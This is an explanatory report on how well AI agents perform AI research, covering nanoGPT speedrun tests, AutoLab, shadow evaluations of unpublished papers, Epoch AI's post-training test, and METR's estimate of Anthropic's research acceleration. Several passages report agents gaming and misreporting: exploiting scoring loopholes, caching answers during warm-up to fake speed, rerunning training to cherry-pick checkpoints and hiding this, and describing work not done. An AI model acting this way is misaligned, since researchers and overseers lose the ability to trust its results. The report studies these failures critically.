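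Four records credit an AI agent, and METR judged none of these contributions to be deep. Intology's Locus, for example, combined several calculations into one kernel. Another agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human contributions look much the same, though four records are too few for a firm comparison. A person shares the credit for each record, so it is unclear how much the agents did alone and how often they failed first.

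Shallow and moderate changes together account for a 21-fold speed-up over the history of the contest, and all the deeper ideas for a further factor of only about 1.5. Agents that never had a deep idea could therefore still have contributed a lot, though they would probably not have produced Muon, the idea that mattered most outside the contest.

To see what agents could do without human help, METR (2026) started six models from record 78, at which point training took less than 86 seconds. Each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two of the best contestants, that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 in wages. The same budget would buy an improvement of roughly 4% from people. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared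 when METR reran their code.

METR sums up such results in an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones, because they soon run out of ideas that work. METR's older benchmark, RE-Bench, showed the same pattern in 2024.

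The exact amounts are uncertain. If 1% costs $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The comparison also favours people, because METR ignored the human workers' computing costs, while experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' bill. METR thinks a more efficient harness would make the agents cheaper without making their final code much faster.

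The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite came from GPT-5.5, which measured how long each training step took and then rewrote the code that loads the data. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the error reached the target.

Agents have done better in another branch of the contest, where contestants mainly change the optimiser and its settings to reach the target in the fewest training steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May after about 10,000 experiments, beating the human record of 2,990. By August, the human record was 2,600.

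Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then compared 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

Fable 5 is newer than the models METR tested, but that is probably not the only reason for the better result. METR's agents started close to the record, when most of the easy improvements had already been found. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind it and had information that a better method existed, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

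The models differed mainly in how they ran experiments, since nearly all of them found similar ideas. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Deciding which results to trust is part of research judgement, so the contest measures some of that as well as coding skill.

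Small differences in the ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 300 steps, which is much too large for these effects to explain.

### Thirty-six tasks and seven models

Most benchmarks give only a final score, which doesn't show where an agent went wrong. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the whole process on 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark. The tasks cover developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing low-level GPU code. Each comes with a correct but deliberately poor solution, an expert's solution for comparison, and a time limit of two to twelve hours. Seven models attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

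Claude Opus 4.7 came first, with an average of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at 0.65–0.68, and the weakest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.50. The gap between first and last halved when Li and colleagues counted only each model's best attempt, so the weaker models' problem was often inconsistency more than a lack of ability.

One run of Opus 4.7 cost about $90, while three runs of GPT-5.5 cost $50. The best of the three scored 0.77 on average, so running the cheaper model three times was the better buy. This approach depends on having a program that can pick the best attempt, which most research lacks.

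Li and colleagues then scored three parts of the process: how quickly an agent found a good direction, how reliably it turned ideas into working code, and how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks. Every model did well at producing working code, scoring from 0.88 to 0.97. On the model-development tasks, which are the closest to AI research, the agents' code almost always ran, but they were at their worst at keeping their gains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished its runs with only 80% of the best score it had reached during them.

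Part of this problem is easy to fix. Li and colleagues had another AI system improve the harness. That system added an instruction to restore the best version before finishing and a regular prompt to consider a bigger change. The new harness raised scores on software-optimisation tasks but didn't clearly help on other kinds.

Agents with similar scores could also reach them in different ways. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final score, but Gemini reached 84% of its best score on its first attempt and tested only two or three versions on average, while GPT-5.5 started lower and improved over about ten versions. A developer who wanted higher scores from Gemini would have to get it to keep testing new versions.

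Li and colleagues examined the best solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and accepted only three as novel. Sixteen of the 252 exploited a loophole in the scoring, eight of them from GPT-5.5. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to speed up a calculation by computing the answer during the warm-up and returning the stored result once timing began.

The count of three may be too low, since a Claude model sorted the solutions first and people reviewed only those it had labelled novel. It is also unclear how many new ideas human engineers would have had on the same tasks, most of which reward combining known techniques skilfully. Li and colleagues conclude that today's agents are closer to "engineering optimizers" than to autonomous researchers. That fits their results, although stronger models have come out since they finished testing in July.

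### What a fixed score leaves out

A good score doesn't guarantee usable work. METR's *Notes* describe a check on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. An agent that scores 90% on such a benchmark may therefore produce usable work only about half the time, unless somebody gives it feedback.

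Researchers also can't tell from a score whether an improvement will work elsewhere. The nanoGPT maintainer considered many of the agents' adjustments "less useful for helping out on other models", even though they counted fully towards the record. To find out, researchers have to run experiments on larger models, as with the method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4, and these don't fit into a benchmark's time limit.

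Benchmarks can also underrate agents, because they nearly always test an agent working alone, while researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic correct and redirect theirs. METR points out that a person working with an agent might outperform either one alone. An agent that gets stuck after $3,000 of work could still be very useful to a researcher who supplies the next idea.

The biggest thing these tests leave out is the choice of problem. The task has already been judged worth doing, and the agent can usually assume that a better solution exists. Neither is guaranteed in a real project, and sometimes the right decision is to give up early and use the chips for something else. In METR's nanoGPT runs, the harness prompted the agents to continue because they often stopped before they had tried very hard. That makes sense when further progress is possible, but it means the result can't show whether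 an agent can judge when to quit.

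## Tests on open research questions

To find out what agents do without a ready-made score, evaluators have to give them a real research question and judge the answer, and both steps are difficult. An agent may have seen a published answer in training or may find it online. When no answer has been published, few people know enough about the question to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Some developers have relied on conference reviewers to judge their systems' work. Intology's earlier system Zochi produced a paper that a leading language-research conference accepted in 2025. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that an acceptance is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions,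 and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, used another method, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the unpublished findings, even with full internet access. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they are hard to impress with a polished paper that avoids the difficult part.

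The organisers ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Their authors wrote out the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set budgets that should have been sufficient. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for GPUs, and five days, which the organisers later extended to six. It could also use three outside reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper.

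The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the fault and fixed it. People patched one bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise left the agents alone. This was better than expected, as nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the runs that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

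The first paper was about the "personas" of language models, meaning stable patterns in how they behave. It examined whether people can break a persona down into traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. It had also aimed to show that a trained trait would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but gave up on this after an early test found no such effect.

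The agent's later experiments were larger but relied on choices it had made in a hurry. It had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. Training a model on cheerful text will make it use more cheerful words whether or not its character has changed in any deeper way. The agent also found that a rival method did just as well when given the same training budget, which left the paper without its main claim. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

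The second paper concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their examples. The agent's task was to devise a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops, ignores harmless changes, and relies on something particular to this kind of model. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, and spent the remaining days on a paper defending that conclusion.

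Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt must fail. He also wrote that the signals the agent tried don't work in his experience either, so the agent's measurements were probably right, but it concluded too much from them. The paper also offered a simpler detector, which closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

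| Reviewers' scores | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. They still had some value. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and Africa considered one result significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

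The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

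Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Kirgis and colleagues are therefore careful not to conclude that agents can already recognise good research and only have trouble producing it.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that is closer to what the large developers do. Agents had to invent a new post-training technique and beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to the SDPO paper.

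The measure is the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent's method achieves:

(agent's method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique. For example, if a model trained with the existing technique solved 50% of the test problems and one trained with SDPO solved 70%, a model trained with Sol's method would solve 57%. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared models after similar training times and excluded improvements unrelated to the method, Sol's share fell to 15%, or 53% of the problems in this example. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it had already learned.

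Both agents presented their results as much better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best one. Scores vary between runs of the same method, so keeping the best one makes a useless method look useful. If scores in the example typically vary by one percentage point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true average. A method that does nothing would then appear to achieve about 8% of SDPO's gain.

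The agents' reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also described their methods as more original than they were. A researcher who delegated this project would therefore have had to check everything, including how many runs the agent had done to get each number, and the checking could easily have taken more time than the result was worth.

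The evaluation also shows that a test of this kind quickly becomes outdated, because newer models may have been trained on the answer. Epoch AI later tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's results, even though knowing the answer should have removed the need for a new idea. This suggests that carrying out a research idea is harder for agents than their faultless handling of GPUs and code would imply.

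### Choosing a single next step

Anthropic's test of research judgement requires much less of the model, which only has to suggest the next step at each of 129 points where a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour.

The choice of moments favours the model. If a researcher and a model each choose well at 80% of all decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will also choose well at about 80% of the moments at which the researcher chose badly. Judged on those moments alone, it will appear far superior to a researcher who is exactly as good. In practice the mistakes will be related, because some decisions are hard for everybody. But a model could still win at 64% of the moments at which researchers chose badly, as Claude Mythos Preview did, and have considerably worse judgement than they do overall. Anthropic says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison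 of models and people.

The rise from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 is compatible with the later failures of the two research agents, even though those agents ran on a newer model than Opus 4.5, because the tests involve different kinds of decision. Anthropic's sessions dealt with problems such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. These have a cause, and an investigator can tell when they have found it. Opus 4.8 also coped well with decisions of that size in the shadow evaluations, where it reran doubtful experiments and dropped results that didn't hold up. In the TabPFN run, for example, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But it never decided that the whole project needed a new approach. A project consists of many next steps, as Anthropic points out, but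 each step can be sensible while the project as a whole makes no progress.

### Few cases and older models

Two papers and one training method are very little evidence. Kirgis and colleagues did five runs in total and chose questions suited to a top conference. Such questions may require more originality than most work at an AI company.

A larger test reached a similar result in the natural sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with American national laboratories, to propose follow-up projects to their own papers. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet, and the agents could read the list. Nine agents each attempted 15 projects, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions.

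That figure needs some care, since a paper fails if it misses a single condition. Honesty was the most common problem, with 114 papers failing the integrity check, often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Opus 4.8 failed this check on every project, although Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating in its two AI papers. They were looking for attempts to hide or misrepresent results, while a paper can fail the stricter integrity check over one number that doesn't match the logs. They had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported something. Some of the dishonesty in agents' papers may therefore be carelessness that a better procedure would catch, though Epoch AI's repeated training runs are harder to explain this way.

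Another objection is that the models are old. Opus 4.8, Sol and Fable 5 have all had successors, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits might also have held it back in Epoch AI's test, though the restricted model did best in Prime Intellect's nanoGPT comparison.

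Newer models seem better at parts of the work. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 projects, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Opus 5.5. The other six agents never passed it. However, Astra was also the judge, and *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that automated judges agree only weakly with experts. The conditions in *Into the Unknown* are easier to judge because they are more specific than the general ratings Evans studied, but having a model judge its own papers is still not ideal.

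There is little evidence on the latest models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", which leaves open whether it is much better at other tasks. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target in a November test of 25 machine-learning challenges. The agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures.

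Epoch AI has also tried agents on its staff's ordinary work, which ranges from graphic design to planning research projects. In October, the leading models met about 65% of the criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra* that none of six models, including those two, reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Only part of this work is research, but the result makes it less likely that a single new generation of models has solved the problem.

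### Budgets, harnesses and graders

Six days is a short time for a research paper, and the original authors had months and far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had, and that the reviewers objected far more to the choice of experiments and data than to their number. This is convincing for the two main runs but less so for a third, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the TabPFN question. Sol used up most of its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mainly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. A better researcher would have planned the spending, but the budget was still tight for this run.

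Neither evaluation gave a person the same question and budget. A capable researcher who had never worked on TabPFN might also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. SDPO is an even harder comparison because it worked. Many teams try to improve post-training, and papers mostly describe the successes. An agent that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain may be much closer than that to the typical human attempt. The results show that agents can't yet be relied on for publishable research, but not how far they are behind an average researcher.

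The harness is a more serious concern. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. An agent that works for six days depends heavily on its memory of what it has tried and what its instructions were. Because of OpenClaw's bug, the agent lost part of its accumulated context in each crash. There were five crashes in the Personas run and 14 in the TabPFN run.

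Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the two runs failed in similar ways. That argument is weak because the run with more crashes scored lower, although a one-point difference between scores from different reviewers also means little. The Sol run is better evidence for their view. It used OpenAI's own Codex harness, and the agent again ran experiments too small to be conclusive and produced nothing new, although it found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to improve their harness after some pilot runs, and it made sweeping changes based on single observations, much as the research agents had done.

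Nobody has yet put serious effort into a harness for open-ended research and then repeated the test. Before the runs, only one of twelve collaborators ruled out that a stronger harness could turn a failure into a success. Two of the researchers presented the results in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A reader commented that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough are properties of the whole system. Whether a weak harness caused the failures makes no difference to someone who wants to delegate a project today, but it matters a lot for forecasts because companies can improve a harness in weeks.

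The graders might also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Evans's survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, found that scientists rate ideas higher when they resemble their own. This may have helped the agents' early hypotheses and hurt their final papers. Some members of the core team are also, by their own account, known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But anyone can check faults like hand-picked traits and conclusions drawn from six failed attempts, and the agents' own AI reviewers found them too.

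### Why a score helps so much

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, by contrast, the agents did far better than two researchers. They also had to find their own method. The main difference is that a server gave them a score for each attempt.

A score makes up for an agent's poor judgement. When one of the nine weak-to-strong agents gave up on a good idea too early, little was lost, because other agents were trying related ideas and the scores showed which ones worked. The TabPFN agent had to design its own tests. When a small test found nothing, it had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and it had no outside score to correct a bad decision. Both agents in the shadow evaluations began with their most ambitious idea and rejected one idea after another after weak tests, so they ended up with their least interesting one.

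The AI reviews gave the agents some feedback, but the agents could satisfy it without improving the research. If a reviewer objects that the evidence doesn't support a claim, the author can look for better evidence, which may take days and fail, or narrow the claim, which takes minutes and always works. A paper revised fifteen times by narrowing its claims becomes very careful but dull.

Training is probably part of the reason too. Developers reward models for results that a computer can check, so the models have had much more practice at improving a score than at deciding whether a question is worth pursuing. If an AI system could reliably judge research, developers could train agents on its judgments. Evans offers some evidence that this is possible. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted their taste up to 27% better than the leading models did. However, the scientists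 rated ideas, and ratings of finished research would be slower and more expensive to collect.

However, a score isn't enough on its own. Epoch AI's agents had a score and still fell far short of SDPO. About half of the projects in *Into the Unknown* also required a better result on a set measure, and the agents failed those as well as the others. The weak-to-strong problem was easier because experiments were quick, attempts were unlimited, and the human result came from a week of tuning older methods. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong technique and had to match the product of a successful research project. When few small improvements are left to add up, an agent can tell from its score that it is failing, but not what to try next.

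Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving known measures. Their evaluation also excluded guidance from a researcher during the project, which is available at every company. Africa read a progress report during the project and saw the hypotheses shrinking. In a normal working relationship, he could have told the agent on the first day to choose its traits from an established personality model and not to drop the other two methods. OpenAI's goal for 2028 allows for this kind of human supervision, so a useful next experiment would be to let the researchers send their agent one short message a day and see whether the paper improves.

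## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

An agent that can't write a publishable paper may still help a company's researchers improve its models faster. Checking this requires looking at the progress of the company's models as a whole, which METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason.

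METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

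Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but this omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Readers could also take it to mean that Anthropic releases new models twice as often, whereas METR was estimating how fast the models improve.

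### How a capabilities index works

Single benchmarks become too easy too soon to track progress over two and a half years, so a capabilities index combines many of them. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each model has a number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty. The formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI feeds in all the known scores, and a program finds the values that fit them best.

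The index can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. If a 2024 model and a 2025 model share one benchmark, and the 2025 model shares a harder one with a 2026 model, all three can go on the same scale. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, and had scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

Such a scale has no natural unit, so a point near the top may not represent as much progress as a point near the bottom. Suppose three models released at six-month intervals score 40, 50 and 70. The pace of progress would seem to have doubled. But if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the third model might deserve a 60, and the pace would not have changed.

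METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic's pace has hardly changed, or that it has almost tripled. METR's judgement that the pace has roughly doubled also relies on other evidence, much of which isn't public.

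### A new slope or a single jump

To estimate a change of pace, an analyst can plot each model's score against time and fit a line that is allowed to bend. With t as the number of years since October 2025, the line is

score = s + b·t + c·max(0, t)

Before the bend, scores rise by b points a year. Afterwards they rise by b + c, so the acceleration is (b + c) ÷ b. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

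In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads the recent slope as about 29 points a year. That would imply an earlier slope of about 15, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

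A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. If an index that used to rise 15 points a year gains 29 because progress has sped up for good, it should gain another 29 the next year. But if 14 of those points came from one unusually large model, the yearly gain should fall back to 15. A one-time jump became a real possibility in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cited leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and warned that the jump in scores might be temporary.

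The unreleased models are the best evidence against the objection that there was a single step at Mythos and no other change. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from the public models alone. But the later unreleased models kept scoring higher than the old trend plus a single step would predict. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation of one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

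Even so, part of the increase may have been a jump. dprkay had Claude refit METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, it is 1.69 times the old one. With so few data points, nobody can tell these versions apart with much confidence. But the difference matters for forecasts of 2027, because a company can't count on repeating a jump.

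### Why the industry's figure is lower

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other developers' scores would then overstate what their models can do, and including them could hide some real acceleration.

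The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

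On this account, each company has doubled its pace once, and Anthropic did so about a year after OpenAI. That would also explain the figure of 1.4. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and for most of that time the industry as a whole was already progressing at OpenAI's faster pace. Recent progress therefore looks like a smaller acceleration than it would against a slower baseline.

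| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 to 1.69 |
| METR, overall judgement from all evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

### How much of the acceleration AI has caused

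METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. METR had no otherwise identical company without agents to compare Anthropic with, so it reached this estimate by considering what else could have changed.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the faster progress is computing power, since bigger training runs produce better models even without new ideas. But Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain faster progress only if it began to grow faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident this isn't the explanation. METR was well placed to check, because the data it received included Anthropic's compute for each kind of training. dprkay points out that METR's wording may rule out a faster trend in compute without ruling out one unusually large step, so it doesn't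 fully settle whether Mythos was a jump.

Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one thought it was probably the biggest factor. But steady hiring, like growth in compute, was already part of the old trend, so hiring could explain a speedup only if the number of researchers grew faster than before. New researchers also usually need time before they contribute much.

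METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in why progress sped up in late 2025. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work as late as February 2026. A model released in late 2025 also came from research done months earlier, with weaker agents. Given these dates, AI is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the speed-up.

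METR and nostalgebraist therefore largely agree about how the acceleration began, but they disagree about what keeps it going. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's faster pace shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough. OpenAI then kept up its faster pace, so a company can evidently sustain one for a long time without AI causing it.

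An analysis by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of AI capabilities. For three of them, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes within the same few months, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration.

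OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. If agents now cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect a second acceleration in OpenAI's scores in 2026, but nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in them. That counts against METR's guess, although public scores leave out unreleased models and OpenAI's agents may have helped less than Anthropic's. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, which is some evidence of a second acceleration there, though agents probably didn't start it.

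Anthropic's staff don't agree on AI's share either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's main reasons for the 80% figure are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

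### Would the agents have to be that good?

One way to check the guess is to calculate how much more work agents would have to help researchers get done to double the pace of progress. Cotra shows that it is much more than twice as much. Suppose that growing compute and better methods each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of researchers' work, so researchers would have to get nine times as much done to triple it.

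Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. This is close to the average answer Anthropic's staff gave in informal emoji polls on Slack, which was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

The match is less impressive than it looks because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and because people can be much faster at their own tasks while still waiting for the same training runs. Other estimates of uplift are far lower. The table applies the calculation above to each, still assuming compute and methods contributed equally.

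| Evidence | How much more work researchers do | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff survey, on its simplest reading | 1.7 times | 1.15 times |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 times |

For the estimate, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding agents multiplied their code output by eight but didn't help with anything else. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, which Anthropic itself doubts.

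Only the polls imply an effect as large as METR's guess of 80%. The guess could still be right, because the two other Anthropic figures date from the first half of 2026 and Claude's share of the work had risen to 26% by August. But it would require either a very steep rise in the agents' usefulness during 2026 or strong support from the redacted evidence. Without either, a contribution of a third to two-thirds of the acceleration would fit the public evidence better.

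### People still do the research

According to Brinsa's summary, METR mainly describes AI helping people do research. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Of the four degrees of automation, this covers help on request and delegated tasks, with perhaps a few delegated projects. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace with agents that still depend on people for direction, and agents can have a large effect before they become automated researchers.

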